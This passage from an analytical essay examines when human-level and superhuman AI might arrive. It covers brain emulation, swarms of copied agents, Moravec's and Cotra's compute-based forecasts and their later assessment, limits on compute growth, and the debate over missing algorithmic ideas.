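Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is a level below which the details stop affecting the result. A program that emulates an old computer tracks the bits in that computer's memory and ignores the electrons, because the electrons make no difference as long as the bits are right. Brains may also have such a level, and most of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that it lies somewhere between a network of individually firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if there is no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

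They also claimed that no single technology has to come first, since work on scanning, translation and simulation can proceed at the same time. They contrasted emulation with AI, for which they saw no clear way to measure how far off success was.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review how far the work has come since that plan:

| Part | Achieved by 2025 | Still missing |
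|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains | Cheap checking of mammal brains; data on which molecules sit where |
| Translation | AI that traces neurons, helping to cut the cost of each from about $16,500 to about $100 | A reliable way to infer what a neuron does from its structure |
| Simulation | Simplified models approaching the size of a human brain | Data to set the models' parameters; more memory and faster links between chips |

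Some of what is missing, such as a wiring diagram of the human brain, is only expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to check by hand. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A summary of the review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), forecasts that the price will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the cost of a human brain map to about $86 billion. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports another finished map, of the complete brain of a male fruit fly.

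Money alone won't supply the rest. Slices of dead tissue show which neurons touched but not how they behaved, so researchers also have to record from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet capture every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. They call the alternative, working out function from structure, an unsolved challenge, which makes it a gate in the terms used above. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Scientists mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but a validated emulation of that worm is still a future goal.

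It may also be hard to tell whether an emulation has worked, because convincing behaviour is poor evidence that anyone has copied a brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal with a worm's wiring diagram and a fly's body. The researchers trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the creature walked very realistically. This taught them nothing about worms or flies, since the added network could make up for a brain unrelated to the body.

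The caution also applies to larger projects. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and doubts about whether it will be feasible or useful.

Emulation is therefore a long way off, and other kinds of AI will very probably arrive first. It still matters to whether human-level machines are possible, because its requirements are unusually explicit. A sceptic can be asked which of these requirements can never be met.

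### From human level to far beyond

Chalmers accepts that a perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original, but argues separately that machines would go further. He counts a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects progress past the human level mainly because most ways of building AI can be extended. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, developers will probably be able to improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, although engineers could run emulated brains faster or modify them.

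One possible objection is that humans are already at the upper limit of intelligence, or at a level that nobody can find a way to surpass. Chalmers finds this implausible but possible. It would be a strange coincidence, because human brains have to grow in the womb and run on food, and a data centre has neither restriction.

Genewein and colleagues give a more concrete reason. Developers can speed up a digital mind by giving it more compute, enlarge its working memory, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can also share what each learns far faster than people can teach one another. If the trends of the past decade held for another ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies of each of today's running AI systems than there are people on Earth.

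Their strongest argument concerns millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to see how these copies together could fail to count as superintelligence, even though no single copy is cleverer than a human. On that view, the open question is whether anyone can keep scaling up for long enough.

Some arithmetic shows why the idea is attractive. On their definition, a superintelligence has to beat a group of about 30,000 experts working for ten years, which comes to 300,000 working years. If each copy thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, 3,000 copies could put in as many working years in one year.

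But total working years are an imperfect measure of what a group can do. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human, and a large group of average people can't necessarily do the work of a research institute. This matters less if, as they expect, the first AGI is superhuman at many tasks. Human organisations also gain from having members who know different things, whereas copies of one system may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much near-identical systems can gain from working together.

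Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways to superintelligence: scaling, groups of agents, paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement. Copying draws on only the first two. Nobody knows what new abilities further scaling will produce. Groups of agents might work like a centrally directed company or like a market, and researchers understand little about how new abilities emerge in either. Recursive self-improvement might accelerate sharply or slow to a stop. Even so, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of systems as well as individual ones.

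### Whether a swarm can be superintelligent

The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct challenge to the argument from copies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He distinguishes speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that many agents working in parallel can finish a job sooner but do much less to expand what the system can do. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents rises, and may stop.

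Naam compares these results with the assumptions in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. With a hundred agents, the measured gains are already far smaller than the assumed ones, and when he extends both curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. He also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, ten times as many tokens would yield about 25% more experiments.

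The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than they look because they don't isolate the effect of adding agents. A lab can run only as many experiments as its chips allow, however many ideas its agents produce, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into planning better experiments. The figures do show that AI activity is a bad measure of research output. The experiments on groups of agents bear more directly on Naam's claim, though he says there are fewer such experiments than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the results.

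Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, doubts that the point matters much while the underlying models keep improving so fast. A swarm of better agents can do more even if making the swarm larger helps only a little. This is a fair reply about the future of AI in general, though it implies that most of the gain would come from better models rather than from copying.

The work of Genewein and colleagues suggests a different answer. Today's groups of AI agents mostly consist of one general-purpose model under different instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, while human organisations gain from both. AI agents could also communicate far more than people can, so the head of an AI company might in effect talk to every employee. Naam's data come from groups that have barely begun to use these advantages, so there is room for improvement, though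 that is not evidence that it will happen.

The argument from copies relies on speed as well as numbers. Each copy would think much faster, and a fast thinker can follow a long chain of reasoning that a thousand slow ones couldn't split between them. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their definition of superintelligence, so Naam's concession about speed is larger than it first appears.

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is the best-known success of a swarm and strong evidence of what a large group can do, but it doesn't show that the proof required one. A single agent might have found the same proof if it had run for long enough, in which case the other agents only made the work faster.

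Naam's argument mainly weakens the idea that copies of *today's* models would be enough for superintelligence. It gives much less support to the claim that superintelligence is impossible, which he doesn't make. If he is right, each copy has to think better before having many of them helps much, and whatever makes them better may be the missing breakthrough.

### Easy calls and hard calls

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is an easy call that people can build machines smarter than themselves. They consider the date a hard call and don't claim to know it.

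Chalmers made the same separation in 2010, when he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Specialist forecasters have not predicted dates well either. In 2021, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. That forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away.

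Proving that something is possible also does not show which tools are needed to achieve it. Birds were proof that flight was possible more than a hundred million years before anyone built an aeroplane, but people still had to develop a light engine and a method of control.

The more carefully someone defends the possibility of AI, the less the defence implies about existing technology. When Chalmers answers Penrose, he allows that an artificial mind might have to exploit exotic quantum processes. This preserves the claim that people can build one, but if Penrose were right, every chip now in use would be the wrong kind of machine, and every route to an artificial mind would require new hardware. Similarly, a working brain emulation would prove that a computer can think without showing that a language model can.

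A design whose parts all exist could show that today's tools are enough. The 2024 forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* argues that the field is getting close to one. Eight years earlier, its author could say only that it must be possible for a computer to understand language, because humans do. By 2024 the author could sketch a candidate for AGI: a network with about ten trillion parameters, trained on text, images and other data, then trained further by reinforcement learning on multi-step problems, and able to search and plan while it runs. The post gives even odds of AGI by 2029 and of superintelligence by 2032.

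A design sketch is a better kind of evidence than the existence of brains, because people can check it part by part. Most parts of the sketch are larger versions of things developers had already built. The last part is "some way of actively learning", which the post doesn't specify.

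## Hardware as the missing piece

Anyone with enough computing power could have built most of that sketch. Some people have long believed that computing power is the main thing AI lacks. In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. The computer was far too slow, and he concluded that AI would have to wait for enormously faster machines. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that researchers lacked theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy jokingly put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

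### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina picks out edges and movement, which robot vision programs also do. It makes about a million such detections per image and handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

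1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching a whole brain should take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that computing power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody has measured that fraction, so the check is weak.

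Moravec had been revising his figures for more than twenty years by then:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
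| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between his last two estimates, he raised the computing power required tenfold and cut the target price to a tenth, which made the target a hundred times harder to reach. The date barely moved, because computing costs had fallen faster than he expected. Such forecasts are attractive because large errors in the hardware estimate change the date only slightly. In the late 1990s computers were doubling in speed every year, and at that rate a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by little more than three years.

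But a forecast like this only predicts when the hardware will be ready. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. The machine passed 10 trillion operations per second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for a human brain, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

Moravec answered that AI researchers could rarely use the biggest machines. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second. In the 1990s researchers got faster machines, and their programs began to read text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. The extra speed also let programs that learned from examples outperform the hand-tuned programs that had worked best on slow machines. So hardware can make an old idea useful, and progress that looks like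 the result of faster chips may also depend on ideas from years earlier.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) went further, using the same trend to forecast intelligence greater than a human's within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He acknowledged how little anyone knew about how much computing power the brain has. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that existing hardware fell short by ten orders of magnitude. Vinge thought superhuman machines might never come if the second group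 was right.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind. Modern developers also have to train one, which takes far more. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much compute training would take and when somebody could afford it. She was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did but need not be superintelligent.

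She first estimated the model's size. She put the human brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, because evolution's designs are better. She inferred from the proportions of existing neural networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

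The training cost then follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one second of experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model has to learn from. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H is the "horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a research project might take months.

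The horizon length, H, was her largest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so training with a horizon of a year takes about 30 million times as much computation as training with a horizon of one second. Her median estimates for this kind of model therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

She added three comparisons with biology. For the first, she calculated that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Machines learn less efficiently than children, so she multiplied this by a thousand. For the second, she assumed that the number of examples depends on the information in the human genome, about 750 megabytes, and so is much smaller than the parameter count suggests. For the third, she estimated all the computing that animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared. The average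 ancestor was probably something like a tiny worm, with about 10²¹ alive at a time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
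| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Unknown | 10% |

The distributions around these medians were wide, and some included amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra cut off everything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, because she thought some company would probably have built transformative AI already if it were that cheap.

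The last row of the table allows for a missing idea. It gives a 10% probability that the methods of 2020 would need more compute than evolution used, perhaps because no amount of training would find a network that works. She thought 25% would also be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would get to 50%. One of her reasons was that, by her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training used less compute than animal brains perform in a single second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. When she calculated dates, she assumed this 10% meant no transformative AI before 2100, which is pessimistic because somebody could still find a better method.

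### Turning compute into a date

Cotra used three trends to convert FLOP into years. She assumed that the compute required under each hypothesis would halve every two to three and a half years as methods improved, up to a limit, and that the compute a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. She also assumed that the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it equaled 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

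A simplified calculation for the second row of the table shows how these trends combine. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Under this hypothesis, the FLOP requirement halves every three years.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³¹ | 10¹⁷ | $100 trillion | About $1 million |
| 2030 | 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $620 billion | $5.7 billion |
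| 2035 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $49 billion | $32 billion |
| 2036 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $29 billion | $45 billion |

If this hypothesis is right, somebody can afford the training run in 2036. The other hypotheses give earlier or later dates. After weighting all the hypotheses, Cotra arrived at a median of 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

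Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of forecast is unsound. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. He argues that someone who knew exactly what they were doing could build a human-level mind with less compute than a brain uses, because brains are slow, noisy and wasteful. So the brain's compute is a poor guide to how much any particular method will need, and nobody has a method for building AGI.

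Cotra's model lets the requirement fall over time along a smooth curve, and she says that her estimates assume the methods of 2020. Yudkowsky expected a change too large for such a curve, after which nobody would be training anything like the networks of 2020. Cotra estimated when the hardware gate would open on one route, while Yudkowsky expected another route to open first.

Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that Yudkowsky's objection mostly moves the date earlier, since a better method makes AI cheaper to build. A calculation based on known methods can then give a rough latest date, even if it is useless for predicting the exact year. I find this persuasive only as far as Cotra's last row allows.

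 If known methods would fail at any scale people could afford, there is no latest date to calculate.

### How the forecast fared

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She came close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was to assume that methods would improve by about 30% a year, but later measurements put the figure near 200%, or a threefold gain.

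Her estimate rested mainly on one paper, about how much compute newer image-recognition networks needed to match an old one. The paper found that this amount halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test more easily than to a broad ability. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, with little left to gain on easy tasks and much faster improvement in methods for the hardest ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

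In total, she and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. If we assume threefold yearly gains from better methods in the simplified calculation above and remove her limit on those gains, the date when the compute becomes affordable moves from 2036 to 2028, with nothing else changed.

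Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into it and got 2030. Alexander treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one number brings the model into line with what informed people now expect. But those expectations are also forecasts, so this agreement is weaker evidence than an actual arrival date would be, particularly as both draw on the same recent trends.

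Some critics noticed the weak point early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He mainly meant the assumption that chips would keep improving, but he also pointed out that the figure for progress in methods had little support. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster progress in methods and criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges. Ranges might have shown how much her forecast depended on the rate of progress in methods. As it was, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

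Alexander gives Yudkowsky a mixed verdict. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. The biggest surprise was the arrival around 2024 of models that use extra compute to think before they answer, but Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly disagree, because this was a new way of turning compute into ability and Cotra's model did not include it. Yudkowsky's doubts about deep learning have held up less well than his argument that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because people would find something else first if deep learning was going to take that long.

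### A trillion times more compute

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment that comes close to separating the effect of hardware from that of ideas. He asked whether researchers would have built transformative AI within a few years if everyone's computers had suddenly become a trillion times more powerful in 2020, at the same price and without any new insight into AI. He sketched several things they could have tried, including a gigantic language model, an agent trained on a vast library of video games, simulated evolution and a detailed brain simulation.

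People who answer yes think that the ideas of 2020 were good enough and only hardware was missing. Those who answer no think that at least one idea was missing, and that even a trillion-fold increase in compute could not make up for it. Most people will give a probability, which measures how confident they are in the hardware view.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the imaginary researchers could use about 10³⁵. On Cotra's weights, that gives them roughly an even chance. Kokotajlo thought their chances were much better. His answer affects the forecast dates because forecasters have to spread whatever probability they give over the twelve orders of magnitude, and the compute used in real training runs is growing through that range.

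Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 would be enough, and spreads that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year since 2020 has covered about six of them. If nothing built so far counts as transformative, the first 40 percentage points are ruled out. Of the remaining 60, 40 lie within the next six orders of magnitude and 20 beyond them, so the person should now give two chances in three that the rest of the trillion is enough. Failure so far is therefore fairly mild evidence for a missing idea, since it lowers the estimate only from 80% to about 67%.

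This calculation counts better methods as extra chips. At the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, physical compute alone has grown only about 2,000-fold in six years, or a little over three orders of magnitude. The thought experiment is partly about whether more chips could have replaced all those improvements in method.

It also leaves out data. A trillion times more compute is of limited use to a developer who has run out of training data, and Cotra likewise assumes in her estimates that developers have the data and training environments they need.

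### How fast compute is growing, and what could stop it

Effective compute grows about tenfold a year at the rates given earlier, with cheaper compute contributing a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and better methods 3. The figure for better methods is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which work out at about 2.8, 3 and 4 times a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of about 6 times a year, which would double the overall rate.

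Investment is growing faster than 2.5-fold a year at some companies. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Growth like that can't last long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year from $40 billion, after three years it would be about $2.6 trillion a year, more than 8% of the output of the United States. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level a year or two later. If investment stopped growing, cheaper chips and better methods would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. The next six orders of magnitude would then take about nine years, compared with less than six at present rates. If methods also stopped improving,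 cheaper chips alone would take almost six years to raise effective compute by one order of magnitude.

Physical limits could bite at about the same time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would permit by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
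| Delays in moving data during training | 3 × 10³¹ |

Power was the tightest of these limits, but it still allowed a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. On the trend in physical compute, runs would reach that size around 2030. If methods become three times as efficient each year for ten years, such a run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is close to the requirement under the hypothesis Cotra thought most likely. If she was right about the requirement, the current build-out could nearly meet it before reaching these limits.

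Power and chips are bottlenecks. Engineers know how to build power stations, grid connections and chip factories, so a buyer with unlimited money could have more of all of them after a few years. For now, Epoch AI describes demand for AI chips as continuing to outstrip supply. A lack of money isn't a gate either, because an unlimited budget would remove it.

Data could be either, depending on whether the substitutes for human text mentioned earlier need a new technique. They may need one for subjects where a computer can't check the answer. In any case, the data limit in the table is well above the power limit.

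The last row of the table comes closest to a true hardware gate. Each training step has to wait for the one before, and signals take time to travel between chips. A run that has to finish within months can therefore include only a limited number of steps, however many chips the developer buys. Getting past this limit would take faster connections or a training method with fewer steps. But the limit is about a hundred times higher than the one from power, so other constraints will probably slow developers down first.

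Even ordinary chip progress depends on invention. Moravec writes that engineers in the mid-1970s warned that chips were about to stop improving, because their parts were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to make them, and heat and stray currents were getting worse. Chipmakers switched to light of shorter wavelength and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions had been sitting in research laboratories for years. A steady hardware trend can therefore depend on many small breakthroughs that happened to come in time. These past successes are a limited reason to trust the trend, because nobody can be sure that laboratories have the next solution ready.

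Each tenfold increase in compute is taking less time now than it is likely to in the late 2030s. A forecaster who thinks compute is the missing piece, but doesn't know how much is enough, should therefore put more probability on each of the next few years than on each of the later ones.

### If the software comes last

Hardware might instead be ready long before anyone knows how to use it. Vinge thought this likely in 1993. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so thinking machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*.

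If hardware comes last, the first human-level system barely fits on the largest machine available. Its owners can run it only slowly or in small numbers until they get more chips. If software comes last, the necessary hardware has been getting cheaper for years by the time the program works. Its owners can run a great many copies at once, or fewer copies much faster than a person thinks, and the copies can then work on improving the software. The world would go from having no such systems to having a great many with little warning.

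The jump grows with the length of the delay. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, a ten-year delay lets the same budget run about 58 times as many copies. If a $1,000 computer matches a brain by 2030, as Moravec forecast, and the right program appears that year, $10 billion worth of these computers could run ten million human-level minds.

The contrast is less sharp under the present paradigm, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Cotra's figure for training a brain-sized network with a short horizon is 10³¹ FLOP. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs machines that perform about 10²⁴ FLOP per second. The finished model needs only 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the same machines could run about 100 million copies of it once training ends. Even if hardware is the last piece to arrive, there may be many copies from the start.

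Other considerations make a long delay less likely. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so better hardware tends to lead to better software, as it did in the 1990s. The first version of a new method may also be weak or inefficient, in which case people would see it improve over several years. Companies could move today's chips from existing models to a better one within days, so it doesn't matter much that those chips are already busy. The amount of compute the missing method needs matters more. Steven Byrnes thinks it could run on remarkably little hardware, so he expects its arrival to be abrupt.

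## New ideas as the missing piece

John McCarthy's joke about Newtons and Einsteins expressed the serious view that if researchers lack the right ideas, faster computers will only run the wrong programs faster, and superintelligence will have to wait until someone finds those ideas. People who hold this view disagree about how many ideas are missing, what they are, and whether today's AI could help find them.

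### Attempts to count the missing ideas

McCarthy told more than one version of the joke. In one, which Guillén Torres dates to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, AI needs five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding. At the cost given earlier, that funding comes to about $7 billion, less than Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026, so by McCarthy's reckoning the field now lacks only the physicists.

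In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) said that human-level AI would not come from computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks, or more entries in Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts. His estimate of when it would arrive was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He still thought the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough.

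McCarthy also had a rule for spotting a missing idea. If a program needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its designers don't understand how the person does it. In the board game Go, his example, human players divide the board into areas, analyse each one and then work out how they affect one another. Programs didn't do this and played very badly, which he called a "scandalous weakness".

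In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its designers combined neural networks with a search through possible moves and wrote no rule for dividing up the board. McCarthy was right that Go programs lacked something but wrong about what they needed. His 2004 slides also list abilities that a human-level machine must have, such as accepting new facts without a redesign and reasoning about what would have happened if another car had come over the hill. Language models now do both in ordinary conversation. They are bigger neural networks, though they also depend on some newer ideas. The list also includes revising one's own concepts without human help, and whether machines can do this is still disputed.

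Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has a shorter list of missing breakthroughs. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he says human-level AI is several breakthroughs away because AI still needs to understand language properly, direct its own thinking towards what is useful, and build up concepts and theories instead of starting from scratch each time. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* adds the ability to discover useful large-scale actions, so that a machine can plan to "catch a flight" without planning every movement of its legs. Russell doesn't conclude from this that human-level AI is far off. He cites how soon Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

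The programmer John Carmack, who helped create the video game *Doom* and later founded an AI company, gave the lowest estimate of how many key insights were missing. He said in 2022 that there were probably fewer than six, and that each could be written on the back of an envelope.

The number of missing ideas matters less than it seems if people can look for all of them at once. Suppose that each idea takes five years to find on average, with the same chance of success every year. If each search can begin only when the previous one has ended, six ideas take 30 years and thirty ideas take 150. If all the searches run side by side, the expected wait for the last of n ideas is

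5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years

This gives about 12 years for six ideas and 20 years for thirty. So a forecaster who expects a very long wait has to think that the ideas depend on one another, that some are exceptionally hard, or that nobody is looking in the right place.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

All three possibilities appear in an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written exchange from 2025 with Abram Demski. Both men work on AI safety. Benson-Tilsen's case has four premises:

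1. A very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas.
2. Evolution found such ideas through a long and varied search, with rich feedback about which ones worked.
3. People have found few of them, and those few are not very impressive.
4. The performance of current AI is not strong evidence that these few are enough.

He concluded that nobody knows enough to be confident about the date, so forecasters should spread their probability over many decades. He gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. Demski had put the chance of AGI by then at about 60%, though he admitted that his forecasts swung between years and decades depending on whom he had talked to lately.

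The first premise rests on a comparison with engineering. Heaps of steel don't turn into bridges, and large vats of amino acids don't turn into living things, because bridges and living things need a particular structure. Benson-Tilsen uses "algorithmic idea" to mean something equally general, such as how a learner organises its feedback, rather than a trick for recognising faces.

The second premise explains why Benson-Tilsen thinks AI companies may be searching in the wrong place. Natural selection can favour a small genetic change that makes a brain learn slightly better over twenty years, because selection acts on how the whole animal fares over its life. AI developers mostly reward a network for tasks that end quickly, and they try out new methods in small training runs before they pay for big ones. He therefore expects AI to be very strong on short tasks with clear answers and weak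 on slow, open-ended ones.

For the fourth premise, he pointed to three shortcomings: models did badly on truly new or creative tasks, they needed far more examples than people do, and a person who knew everything a model knew would do much more with it. Demski agreed that all three described the models of the time. When he asked a model about standard category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, he found no errors, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way.

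Benson-Tilsen also thinks that when a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their opinion of the machine but overlook the possibility that the task required less general intelligence than they thought.

He says AI improved so fast because developers trained it on almost everything people had written. There is little more writing to add, so the gains it produced are a poor guide to later progress. Human writing also leaves out some of what a learner would need. Mathematicians publish the finished proof without the false starts and hunches that led to it, so a network trained on proofs gets very little information about how people discover them.

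### Demski's replies

Demski accepts that imitating people has a ceiling, but points out that companies had already changed their method twice to get past such limits:

| Training method | In leading models from | Highest level it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Predict human text | 2018 | What people can write |
| Reward answers that people prefer | November 2022 | What people can recognise as good |
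| Reward answers that a computer can check | September 2024 | Whatever a computer can test |

The last limit is well above human ability in some fields, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

In his other main reply, Demski responds to someone who had compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole at an earlier debate. That person argued that optimists can suggest a fix for each flaw critics name in current systems, but that flaws nobody has yet thought of will keep appearing. Demski answers that developers don't have to anticipate these flaws, because they can see when a method fails and try another. (He thinks AI safety is different, because the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could be the last.) He adds that developers don't have to fix every flaw themselves, because AI can take over the work once it is good enough at AI research.

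He also pointed out that even if a strong mind needs several ideas and silicon doesn't contain them by chance, it doesn't follow that the ideas are far away. By the same reasoning, bridges would be a long way off, even though engineers are trying to build them and know how.

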